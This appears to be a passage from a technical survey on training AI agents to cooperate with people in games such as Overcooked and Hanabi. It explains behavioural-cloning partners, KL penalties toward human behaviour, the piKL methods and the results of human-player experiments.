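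In the other starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the reinforcement learning didn't work very well, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the BC policy was a very poor model of people, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong behaviour from its partner. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing them.

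They also checked how well each policy predicted what people did in the recorded human–AI games. The BC policy and the human proxy were decent predictors, while the self-play and PBT policies were poor ones. A self-play agent has learned to respond to a partner like itself, so its own policy is in effect its model of the person. The BR-BC agent's model is the BC policy, which predicted real people less accurately than it predicted the proxy, but still much more accurately than a self-play policy did.

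In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, while the BR-BC agent used either pot depending on the situation. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents stuck to fixed directions, while the BR-BC agent sometimes led and sometimes followed. When carrying a dish to collect soup, it kept to the shorter route even if a person was in the way. When carrying onions, it tended to go whichever way fitted the person's choice.

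BR-BC's advantage over the self-play agents was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably in part because people, unlike the proxy, could adapt to the self-play agents. This ability helped BR-BC less, since people had less to adapt to. BR-BC also couldn't learn to use people's ability to adapt, because its training partner never adapted.

### The robustness explanation

The BC partner resembles a person, but it is also less predictable than a self-play agent. An erratic partner leads the agent into many situations that never come up in self-play, so the agent learns to handle them. Carroll and colleagues consider the possibility that this is the only reason the BC partner helps. If so, an erratic partner that was nothing like a person might work just as well, and nobody would need to record human games.

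They think this is unlikely for two reasons. The PBT agents had the same problems, even though PBT should produce more robust agents than self-play. The coupled planner also did badly with the proxy, even though planners can compute what to do in any situation, including ones that would be unfamiliar to a trained agent.

The PBT comparison is weak evidence because the population had only three members, and copying the best one would have made them more alike. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that agents who train together in a common-payoff game tend to end up playing the same way anyway. The planner is better evidence because it shows that an agent can cope with every situation and still fail by expecting too much of its partner. But the planner might only have needed to expect some clumsiness, without any data about how people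 in particular are clumsy.

A direct test would train one agent with a BC partner and another with an equally skilled and erratic partner that was not modelled on people, then have both agents play with people. Later experiments have addressed the question less directly.

One result suggests that a partner's resemblance to people does matter. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) reports that agents trained with simple BC partners did worse than self-play agents when paired with simulated humans. The study had too little data to make its BC policies realistic enough. If an unpredictable partner were enough, an unrealistic one should have been nearly as useful as a realistic one. But a poor BC policy may be too incompetent for an agent to learn any teamwork from it, so the result doesn't completely rule out the robustness explanation.

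Strouse and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on the other side. They trained 32 self-play agents and saved a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They trained a new agent with all 96 copies as partners, a method they call fictitious co-play. The less-trained copies are unskilled, as some people are, but none of the partners learned from human data. The new agent and a human proxy together delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. This fell to 4.7 when the researchers left the less-trained copies out of training.

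Strouse and colleagues also trained a BR-BC agent. When paired with the human proxy, it did better than self-play, as in the 2019 experiment, but worse than fictitious co-play. Fictitious co-play also did better than BR-BC with 114 human participants. An agent trained with partners that aren't modelled on people can therefore outperform BR-BC. However, the researchers had only five recorded games per layout to split between the practice partner and the proxy, and a better human model might have narrowed the difference.

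BR-BC agents are also not very robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of short tests in which the right action is obvious to a person. In one, the partner has stopped moving, and the agent should take over the partner's work. In another, the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying soup, and should step aside. None of the agents they trained with human models passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-built planner passed 86% of the tests with unusual situations and 95% of those with unusual partners.

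Knott and colleagues then tried starting each training game from a situation in the human recordings, so that the agents would see a wider range of situations. The agents passed more robustness tests but didn't become better teammates on average. With simulated humans, those trained with BC partners earned no more than before, and those trained with hand-built human models earned less. However, the agents already had erratic training partners, which may have given them most of the benefit of extra variety.

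Gessler and colleagues tried a similar idea with self-play agents, which had more room to improve. They paired ten independently trained agents with one another, saved every tenth situation, and used these as starting points for further self-play. They repeated this ten times during training. The agents never trained with one another, so they couldn't settle on shared conventions, but their average cross-play scores still rose sharply in the three layouts where ordinary self-play had trouble.

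| Layout | Cross-play score, ordinary self-play | Cross-play score, self-play from varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in these layouts comes from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. This strongly supports the robustness explanation for AI partners. But they didn't test their agents with people, who may cause problems that AI partners don't. For example, self-play agents had almost no trouble with one another in Cramped Room, but in the 2019 study people scored higher there with the BR-BC agent than with a self-play agent.

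They also tried the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, when a person left plates on several counters, the agents, including those trained with a human model, would stand in a corner or keep picking up the same onion and putting it down. Apparently, training with the BC partner had not exposed them to enough unusual situations to make them generally robust.

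In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that self-play might be enough if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. They trained one agent through self-play for 3 billion timesteps on randomly generated kitchens. With human partners, it scored higher than agents trained with a varied population in a single kitchen, and people rated it more cooperative than any other agent in the study. Self-play can therefore produce a good partner for people if the training is varied enough.

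But varied kitchens don't remove every convention. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested Jha and colleagues' method in a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. With a new partner and new goal locations, it earned about half as much as an agent trained with both varied partners and varied locations. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent, and the one trained with both kinds of variety scored highest. BR-BC wasn't among the six, so the study doesn't show whether a human model would have improved scores further.

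Robustness also has a limit, because preparing an agent for more kinds of partner makes it less able to coordinate with any particular kind. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 paper, explains this in an online discussion, *human ai collaboration*, using a game in which two players must say the same word, "heads" or "tails". A player who knows that the partner is human can probably guess which word to say. A player who has to be ready for any partner can't, because for every partner who says "heads" there could be another who says "tails".

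This matters less in the original Overcooked layouts, where an agent can often see which way its partner is going and adjust. Gessler and colleagues designed new layouts in which the choice is harder to see. In one, only one chef knows which recipe to cook and has to let the other know. Agents trained from varied starts averaged 165 points with their usual partners and −16 with one another, slightly worse than the −12 that ordinary self-play agents managed. (Scores can be negative because the game can deduct points, for instance for serving the wrong dish.)

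## Penalizing departures from human behaviour

A BR-BC agent's objective doesn't refer to human behaviour, so the agent can pick up habits that no person has. The other main way to use human data is to add a penalty to the objective for departing from the anchor policy. The agent usually trains with this penalty in self-play.

### The anchored objective

Take a single decision. Let Q(a) be the average return if the agent chooses action a, let τ be the anchor policy and let π be the agent's own policy. The agent maximizes

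Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where the first term is the expected reward and λ is the penalty weight. This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything in one sum gives

−λ · Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / (τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ))]

The products τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π\*, and the objective becomes

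λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*)

Only the second term depends on the agent's policy, and it vanishes when the two distributions are identical, so the agent does best by playing π\* itself:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

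Suppose that in some Hanabi position people hint nine times as often as they discard, and that λ is 0.5 points. If discarding is worth half a point more than hinting, the agent hints only about 3.3 times as often as it discards. If discarding is worth two points more, the agent discards about six times as often as it hints. If the two actions are worth the same, as with equally good conventions, the agent keeps the human ratio of nine to one.

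When λ is very large, exp(Q(a)/λ) is close to 1 for every action and the agent simply imitates the anchor. As λ approaches zero, the most valuable action takes all the probability, and the anchor only breaks ties. (It also rules out any action to which it gives zero probability, however small λ is.)

λ is in the same units as the return, so doubling every score in a game means doubling λ to get the same behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used much larger values in Hanabi, where their estimates of an action's value could range from −25 to 25, than in games where the range was 0 to 1 or −1 to 1.

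In a longer game, the penalty applies at every decision, so Q(a) has to include later penalties as well as later rewards. With several players, each has its own anchor and penalty. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) states the objective in this form, with 1/η in place of λ, and notes that developers use the same kind of penalty to keep language models close to a trusted reference model during reinforcement learning.

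### A starting point, a partner or a penalty

Researchers can also start self-play from a BC policy by copying its network weights into the agent. This leaves the objective unchanged, so the agent isn't penalized for drifting away from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues found that Diplomacy agents that started this way still moved away from the equilibria that people use, though they did better with human-like players than agents that started from scratch.

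A penalty doesn't require training to start from a human-like policy. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers from scratch with a penalty for departing from a behaviour-cloned policy. Among replayed recordings of human traffic, these drivers caused fewer collisions than drivers trained without the penalty.

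Many systems combine a BC starting policy with a KL penalty. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does this for driving agents. Agents from separate training runs did almost as well with one another as with copies of themselves, which the paper attributes to both the starting policy and the penalty. The comparison can't separate their effects, and agents that share a starting policy might work well with one another but not with people.

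In BR-BC, the BC policy controls the partner and the agent is unconstrained. In self-play with a penalty, the partner is a copy of the agent, so it can also improve on the BC policy but is penalized for departing from it. Bakhtin and colleagues put these methods in a single framework with two penalty weights, one for the players the agent expects to meet and one for the agent itself.

| Weight for the other players | Weight for the agent | Resulting policy |
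|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Behavioural cloning |
| Very high | Near zero | Best response to behavioural cloning |
| Near zero | Near zero | An equilibrium of the original game |
| Moderate | The same | Self-play with a penalty |

An entropy bonus has a similar mathematical form. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a), is high when a policy spreads its probability evenly, and many reinforcement learning algorithms reward it so that agents keep trying different actions. If the anchor τ gives each of n actions the same probability, KL(π‖τ) equals ln n − H(π), so an entropy bonus penalizes departures from uniformly random play. It discourages a policy from always choosing the same action, but it penalizes "always A" and "always B" equally.

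A KL penalty can also keep an agent close to its own current policy rather than to human behaviour. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such a penalty with an entropy bonus. The penalty keeps each update small, but over many updates the agent can still move arbitrarily far from human play.

### Reversing the divergence

The formula π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) depends on putting the agent's policy first in the divergence. Cornelisse and colleagues, like Dizdarević and colleagues, put the anchor first. For a single decision, the best policy is then

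π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (ν − Q(a))

where ν is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people choose A 90% of the time, but B is worth one point more. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.2, an agent penalized by KL(π‖τ) chooses A about 6% of the time, and one penalized by KL(τ‖π) chooses it about 18% of the time. With λ = 0.05, the first agent chooses A about twice in 100 million decisions. The second still chooses it 4.5% of the time, because its penalty for dropping a common human action is larger.

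Jacob and colleagues used both directions, in different games, and found that the choice mattered much less than having some reasonable penalty. Still, a value of λ from a paper that uses one direction is a poor guide to the right value for the other.

### The A/B game with a penalty

So far Q(a) has been a fixed number. In self-play it depends on the partner, whose policy is also changing, and this can make the penalty ineffective.

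Let a match in the A/B game be worth 1 point, and let the anchor choose A 70% of the time. The two players are copies of one agent that chooses A with probability p. Choosing A earns p on average and choosing B earns 1 − p, so A is worth 2p − 1 more than B. Putting this into the solution for π and taking logarithms gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln(0.7/0.3) + (2p − 1)/λ

The left side is the logit of p, and ln(0.7/0.3) is 0.847, so

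logit p = 0.847 + (2p − 1)/λ

The same p appears on both sides because each copy responds to the other. Any p that solves the equation is an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

| λ | Probability of A | Average score with a copy | Average score with a person who chooses A 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
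| 0.2, human convention | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.2, opposite convention | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

At λ = 1 there is only one solution. The copies reach it from any starting point if they keep responding to each other, but they choose B too often to be ideal partners. At λ = 0.2 one solution is almost the best possible response to people, but in another stable solution, at p ≈ 0.02, both copies go against the human convention. They score 0.96 with each other, so a self-play score would hardly reveal the problem. With a person they score 0.31, which is worse than choosing at random.

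The penalty makes the wrong convention less attractive. With the penalty subtracted, each copy gets about 0.74 there, compared with 0.93 at the human convention. But neither copy can gain by moving towards A on its own, because its partner would still be choosing B.

A third solution, at p ≈ 0.36, is unstable and separates the other two. Copies that start above this value move towards the human convention, and those below it move away. An agent that starts as a BC policy, at 0.7, therefore moves towards the human convention, which is a good reason to combine a human-like start with a penalty.

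The second stable solution appears only when λ falls below about 0.27. This threshold is lower when people play more consistently, so the penalty can safely be weaker. It drops to about 0.18 if people choose A 90% of the time and rises to 0.5 if they are evenly split, in which case the two conventions are equally good and the anchor favours neither.

### Adding recorded actions to self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich developed an early form of this approach, which they called observationally augmented self-play. It has no separate anchor policy. The agents train together on the game's reward, and the training objective also includes

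λ · Σ ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a that someone took in it. This is the same imitation loss that behavioural cloning uses, applied at the same time as self-play. It acts directly only on the recorded situations. An anchor policy, by contrast, gives probabilities in any situation, so a KL penalty also applies where nobody has recorded a human decision. (The anchor's predictions may be poor there.)

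Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a theorem about a simpler procedure, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which this procedure ends at that convention. In the example with λ = 0.2, the basin of the human convention is every p above about 0.36.

Their procedure draws a random starting policy, replaces its actions with the recorded ones wherever a recording exists, and then lets the players respond to each other as before. The theorem assumes that this process always converges and that when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best response doesn't move further away. Under these conditions, recordings from a convention never shrink its basin, and at least one possible recording makes it larger.

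The proof of the second part starts with a policy outside the basin and replaces its actions with the convention's, one situation at a time. The policy eventually becomes the convention, which is inside the basin, so one of the replacements must have moved it into the basin. Recording the convention's action in that situation is enough to enlarge the basin.

The theorem covers human data only as a starting point for training. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that holding agents to the data throughout training can create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. In one of their examples, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. But if one agent must always choose A, there is a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B. Reducing λ to zero during training would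 avoid this problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ at 1 in their experiments, and the resulting policies still fitted their partners' conventions.

Experiments tested the method in the traffic, language and stag-hunting games described earlier. In traffic, 20 recorded actions, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough for training to produce drivers that kept to the right side of the road. Behavioural cloning alone couldn't produce a competent driver from so little data.

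In the language game, cloning was enough for the speaker, which only needs to learn which symbol stands for which landmark. It failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn to move to the right place. Self-play with a few recordings worked for both roles, because the agent could learn to move by trial and error and needed the recordings only to learn what the symbols meant.

The stag hunt was harder, since ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting. To get partners that hunted, the researchers trained agents with altered rewards that made plants worthless and gave a small reward for hunting alone. They then trained new agents on recordings of these hunters, under the original rewards. With a moderate amount of data, the new agents often learned the better convention of hunting together, and they earned more than pairs trained together without data.

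The partners in all three games were other trained agents, and the recorded play followed the same convention as those partners. Human players are less consistent, so these results show that the method can select a convention, but not how well it handles people's mistakes and disagreements.

### piKL

Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty to search, which is computation that an agent does during a game to choose its next move. Their algorithm, piKL-hedge, builds on hedge, a standard method for finding equilibria. Hedge simulates a decision many times and gradually favours the actions that would have earned the most against the other players' simulated moves. With the penalty, each simulated policy is

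π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}

where Q(a) is now the average return of action a in the simulations so far, and κ is a number that shrinks as they continue. Once κ is negligible, this becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution derived above.

Their first theorem limits how far the resulting policy can be from the anchor. After enough simulations,

KL(π‖τ) ≤ D/λ

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The idea behind the proof is simple. An agent can always play the anchor policy and pay no penalty. Departing from it can gain at most D in reward, so a penalty larger than D would never be worth paying.

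This bound is too loose to guarantee the right convention. In the A/B game above, D is 1, and a policy of always choosing B has a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.2, from the anchor. The bound excludes that policy only if λ is above 0.83. At λ = 0.2, the bound allows divergences up to 5, and the equilibrium on the wrong convention has a divergence of only 1.1.

A second theorem shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the players approach an approximate equilibrium of the game without the penalty. If both use the same λ, neither could then gain more than λ · ln(1/τ_min) by changing policy, where τ_min is the smallest probability that either anchor gives to any action. For example, if τ_min is 1% and λ is 0.01, neither player could gain more than about 0.05. The theorem doesn't extend to cooperative games.

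In these games, piKL-hedge with a uniform anchor leads to a quantal response equilibrium. In this economic model, everyone makes mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. A human anchor adds information about which actions people are likely to consider.

### Stronger and more human-like in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues found that an agent can become stronger at chess and Go without becoming less human-like. For chess, they used Maia, a set of networks that imitate players of different ratings, each trained on about 10 million online games. For Go, they trained a network on roughly 73,000 professional games. They then added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move.

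At each step, this search favours moves that have a high estimated value or a high probability under the imitation network. The constant c_puct sets how much weight those probabilities get. Grill and colleagues had earlier shown that such a search approximately maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, with the imitation policy as the first argument of the divergence. For a fixed amount of search, raising c_puct strengthens the penalty.

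The researchers measured how often the top-ranked move matched the one a person had played. At each setting, they also ran 1,000 games between the network with search and the network alone. The chess figures below are for Maia1900, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999.

| c_puct | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: win rate against the network alone | Go: human moves predicted | Go: win rate against the network alone |
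|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With most settings, the search was stronger than the network alone and better at predicting people. Prediction fell below the starting level only at 0.5, the weakest penalty, though strength continued to rise. The gains in prediction were small, about one percentage point, but the standard error was only about 0.1.

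The improvement probably arises because people look ahead and a network that only imitates them doesn't look ahead well. Consistent with this, the improvement was much smaller for the network that imitates players rated around 1100, who presumably plan less, and larger in slower games, where people have more time to plan. For the 1900-rated players, it rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games.

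Search without enough weight on human play doesn't have this effect. When earlier researchers used tree search with Maia, with a standard chess engine's settings, its predictions became considerably worse. KataGo, a leading Go program that learned without imitating people, predicted only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

Chess and Go are competitive, so these results concern how to model people, not how to cooperate with them. The researchers didn't test their agents' strength against human players. They did run a similar experiment in Hanabi, using an imitation policy trained on about 236,000 online games.

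| Hanabi agent | Human moves predicted | Average score with a copy, sampling moves | Average score with a copy, always taking the top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| Search with λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| Search without a penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |

Penalized search predicted human moves almost as well as the imitation policy and scored much higher, especially when both players sampled their moves. Search without a penalty also scored well but bore little resemblance to human play. Jacob and colleagues also tested piKL-hedge in Diplomacy. Later researchers tested versions of piKL with human players in Diplomacy and Hanabi, as described in later sections.

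### Eight penalty weights in Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues put the penalty into training instead of search. Their method, human-data-regularized independent PPO (HDR-IPPO), starts with a BC policy and continues with self-play. "Independent" means that each player learns from its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment. The quantity to minimize is

(1 − λ) · L_IPPO + λ · KL(τ‖π)

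where L_IPPO is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and τ is the BC policy. Because λ also reduces the weight on the game, a setting of 0.13 corresponds to a penalty weight of about 0.15 in the usual form, and 0.70 corresponds to 2.3.

To see how much the penalty matters, the researchers trained agents for two-player Hanabi with eight values of λ. All the agents started from the same BC policy and had the same network design and training settings. Each agent then played 5,000 games with a copy of itself and predicted the moves in human games held out of training.

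| λ | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games that scored zero | Accuracy in predicting human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 143 | 0 | 0.327 |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 0.433 |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 0.571 |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 0.605 |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 0.634 |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 0.656 |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 0.663 |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 0.668 |

The agent in the first row used human data only as a starting point. The BC policy it started from predicted 67.4% of human moves, but after self-play without a penalty, the agent predicted only 32.7%. Its cross-entropy loss rose from 0.47 to 7.39, which means it typically gave the action people took a probability of less than one in a thousand.

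That agent still played well with a copy of itself, averaging more than the BC policy's 19.53 points and never losing all three lives in the 5,000 games. But its score collapsed when the researchers paired it with the BC policy, evidently because it had replaced the human conventions with its own.

The agent with λ = 0.01 had the same problem, so a penalty can be too weak to preserve a convention. The other six generally scored more with the BC policy than the BC policy scored with itself, so they had become better players without losing the ability to cooperate with it. Agents with stronger penalties also cooperated well with one another, often about as well as with copies of themselves.

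The highest average self-play score was 23.42, at λ = 0.13. Stronger penalties brought the agents closer to human play but also preserved more of the BC policy's weaknesses. At λ = 0.70, the agents lost all three lives in 113 games. BC policies in Hanabi often fail this way in situations unlike those in the recordings, and a strong penalty makes it harder for the agents to learn different behaviour.

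The researchers also tracked divergence from the BC policy during training. It rose at first for every agent, probably because the part of the network that estimates future rewards started from scratch and gave poor guidance. The divergence then fell under strong penalties but kept growing under weak ones. This may help explain why starting from a human-like policy isn't enough in practice, even though it works in the A/B game and in Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem. In both, the players always know the best response to each other. A neural network has to learn it, and the agent can leave the human convention in the meantime.

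In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a three-player agent without the penalty, starting from a BC policy. The BC policy averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two agents trained with the penalty. The agent trained without the penalty averaged 3.99 with copies of itself and only 6.93 with two penalty-trained agents. This is weaker evidence about conventions because the agent had also become poor at the game itself. The researchers note that other training settings avoided such a decline.

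The agents were best at predicting moves from real games at λ = 0.70 and did best in self-play at λ = 0.13. All the partners in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show which setting would work better with a person.

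## The penalty in Hanabi, tested with human players

Hu and colleagues presented piKL3, a Hanabi agent, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. It uses piKL's penalty at three stages, and they reported two experiments in which it played with people.

piKL3 builds on BR-BC, with one step meant to fix each of three weaknesses. The BC policy may play worse than the people the agent will meet. The agent may learn odd moves that work only with that policy, a problem covered in a later section. It may also blunder in positions that never came up in training.

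### Practice partners of different strengths

Hu and colleagues trained the BC policy on about 240,000 two-player games, which were all the games from a certain period on BoardGameArena, an online board game platform. The teams in these games averaged 15.88 points. Each time a game was used in training, its five colours were swapped at random so that the policy couldn't learn habits tied to one colour, like the self-play code in which "red" meant "play your newest card".

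When the policy always takes its most probable move, it averages 19.72 points with a copy of itself. This is higher than the average for the people it learned from, probably because choosing moves this way leaves out many of their occasional mistakes. Because imitation alone doesn't capture how strong players look ahead, Hu and colleagues used search to generate 250,000 new games and trained a second network to imitate them.

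Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so a separate network, the belief model, predicts them from the history of the game, one card at a time from oldest to newest. For each legal move, the search draws many plausible hands from the belief model, plays each game out to the end with the BC policy making the later moves for both players, and averages the results. It runs 10,000 playouts per turn. A player never has more than 20 legal moves, so each move gets at least 500. The averages serve as Q(a) in the piKL formula, with the BC policy as the anchor.

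The penalty weight λ then roughly sets the simulated player's skill. Suppose people choose a weak move nine times as often as a better one that is worth three points more. The simulated player still favours the weak move by 6.7 to 1 at λ = 10, 4.9 to 1 at λ = 5 and 2 to 1 at λ = 2, but at λ = 1 it favours the better move by about 2.2 to 1. When two moves are equally good, it chooses between them in the same ratio as people do, whatever the value of λ. Stronger simulated players therefore make fewer mistakes but follow the same conventions.

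Each player in the generated games drew its own λ from one of four bell curves, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. Generating the games took 500 GPUs 42 hours. piKL-IL, the network trained to imitate these games, receives the centre of the curve as an extra input, so it can play at four different levels. The procedure can be repeated with piKL-IL making the moves in the playouts, though one round was enough in Hanabi. The original BC policy remains the anchor, which keeps the conventions from drifting between rounds.

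| Human model | Average score with a copy | Average score with piKL3's best response |
|---|---|---|
| BC policy | 19.72 | – |
| piKL-IL, λ around 10 | 21.81 | 22.99 |
| piKL-IL, λ around 5 | 22.06 | 23.10 |
| piKL-IL, λ around 1 | 22.66 | 23.34 |

Even at λ around 10, piKL-IL scores about six points more than the average team in the training games. Hu and colleagues wanted partners ranging from average to exceptional, but these figures suggest that the agent got little practice with weak players.

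### One update of the best response

In the second step, the agent learns a best response to piKL-IL, which switches at random between its four levels from game to game. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the points still to come if it takes action a in situation s. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives reward r and reaches its next decision, s′. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest value in s′. Hu and colleagues changed how the algorithm picks a′:

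a′ = the action that maximizes Q(s′, a′) + λ · ln π_BC(a′ | s′)

This is the action with the highest probability under the piKL formula. The agent chooses its own moves by the same rule, except for some random exploration during training.

Suppose the agent plays a card that fits, which earns 1 point. On its next turn it has three options, with the values and human probabilities below. The example uses λ = 0.1, the setting Hu and colleagues used.

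| Next move | Q | Probability under the BC policy | λ · ln π_BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint "red" | 12.00 | 60% | −0.05 | 11.95 |
| Hint "three" | 12.15 | 2% | −0.39 | 11.76 |
| Discard the oldest card | 11.80 | 38% | −0.10 | 11.70 |

Ordinary Q-learning would pick the hint "three", because it has the highest value. With γ = 0.99, the target would be 1 + 0.99 · 12.15, or 13.03. The modified rule picks the hint "red", so the target is 1 + 0.99 · 12.00, or 12.88. If the old estimate for playing the card was 12.50 and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is 12.54.

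The target uses 12.00, the value of the hint, and not 11.95, the sum. The human term therefore affects which move the agent expects to make next, but Q still measures points alone. (In the anchored objective described earlier, later penalties count towards Q as well.)

In this example, people hint "red" 30 times as often as "three", so the agent will choose "three" only if it is worth at least 0.34 points more (0.1 · ln 30). A gain of half a point would outweigh even a human preference of 100 to 1. The penalty is weak, and Hu and colleagues intended it mainly to settle close decisions in favour of what people usually do.

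### Search during the game

A person may still do something that piKL-IL never did, and the agent's network can respond very badly to an unfamiliar position. In the third step, the agent therefore runs a search with 5,000 playouts before each of its moves. The anchor is now the best-response policy from the second step, so the human data affects this search only indirectly. In the playouts, the partner follows a version of piKL-IL without the skill input, since the agent doesn't know how good its partner is.

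The belief model is particularly useful here because it is a network, so it always produces a guess at the hand. An exact calculation would rule out every hand that doesn't fit the partner's assumed policy. If a person made a move that this policy never makes, no possible hand would be left and the search would have to stop.

Hu and colleagues set λ to 2 for this search, which keeps it close to the best-response policy. If that policy makes one move 100 times as likely as another, the search prefers the less likely move only when it is worth at least 9.2 points more. Few mistakes in Hanabi lose that many points, but playing a wrong card with one life left can. A team with 18 points would drop to zero, and simulating only a move or two ahead is enough to show this.

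### One game with each partner

For the first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, BoardGameArena's forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts, from a well-known Discord group, had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

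The platform had no chat, and random usernames hid which partner was which. The agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal them, and they paused longer when several moves looked about equally good. Teams that lost all three lives scored 0. The testers rated their own skill. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
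|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, but the overall difference is uncertain. piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is about 1.4 times its standard error, treating the scores as independent, and Hu and colleagues don't report a significance test for it.

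The difference is clearer among the 42 testers who didn't call themselves experts. They averaged 11.7 points with a human expert, 16.7 with BR-BC and 16.5 with piKL3. A gap of five points is a little over twice its standard error, though it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison because these groups were combined after the results were known. Still, it suggests that for players of mixed skill, an agent built on human data can be a better partner than an expert stranger.

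The experts may not have been at their best. Hu and colleagues note that the two-player game with standard rules isn't especially popular with advanced players, and that many of them mostly play with people they know. The experts were also paid for their time rather than for points.

The difference between the two agents was not significant. piKL3 scored 0.45 points per game more than BR-BC, or 25 points over all 56 games, and 20 of those points came from a single game. The standard error for the two newcomers implies that one scored 20 with piKL3 and the other scored 0. BR-BC did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players, and piKL3 did better with experts, but the groups are too small to establish either pattern.

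### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues suspected that piKL3's advantage might show up with strong partners, because it had trained with stronger simulated players and was meant to avoid gross errors. They recruited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. This time the experts knew which agent they played with and earned $0.60 for every point.

| | BR-BC | piKL3 |
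|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% |

The p-values are 0.097 for the difference in average score and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 was better. One-sided tests are defensible here because Hu and colleagues had predicted the direction, but two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12. The calculations also treat all 224 games as independent, although as few as 12 people could have played them.

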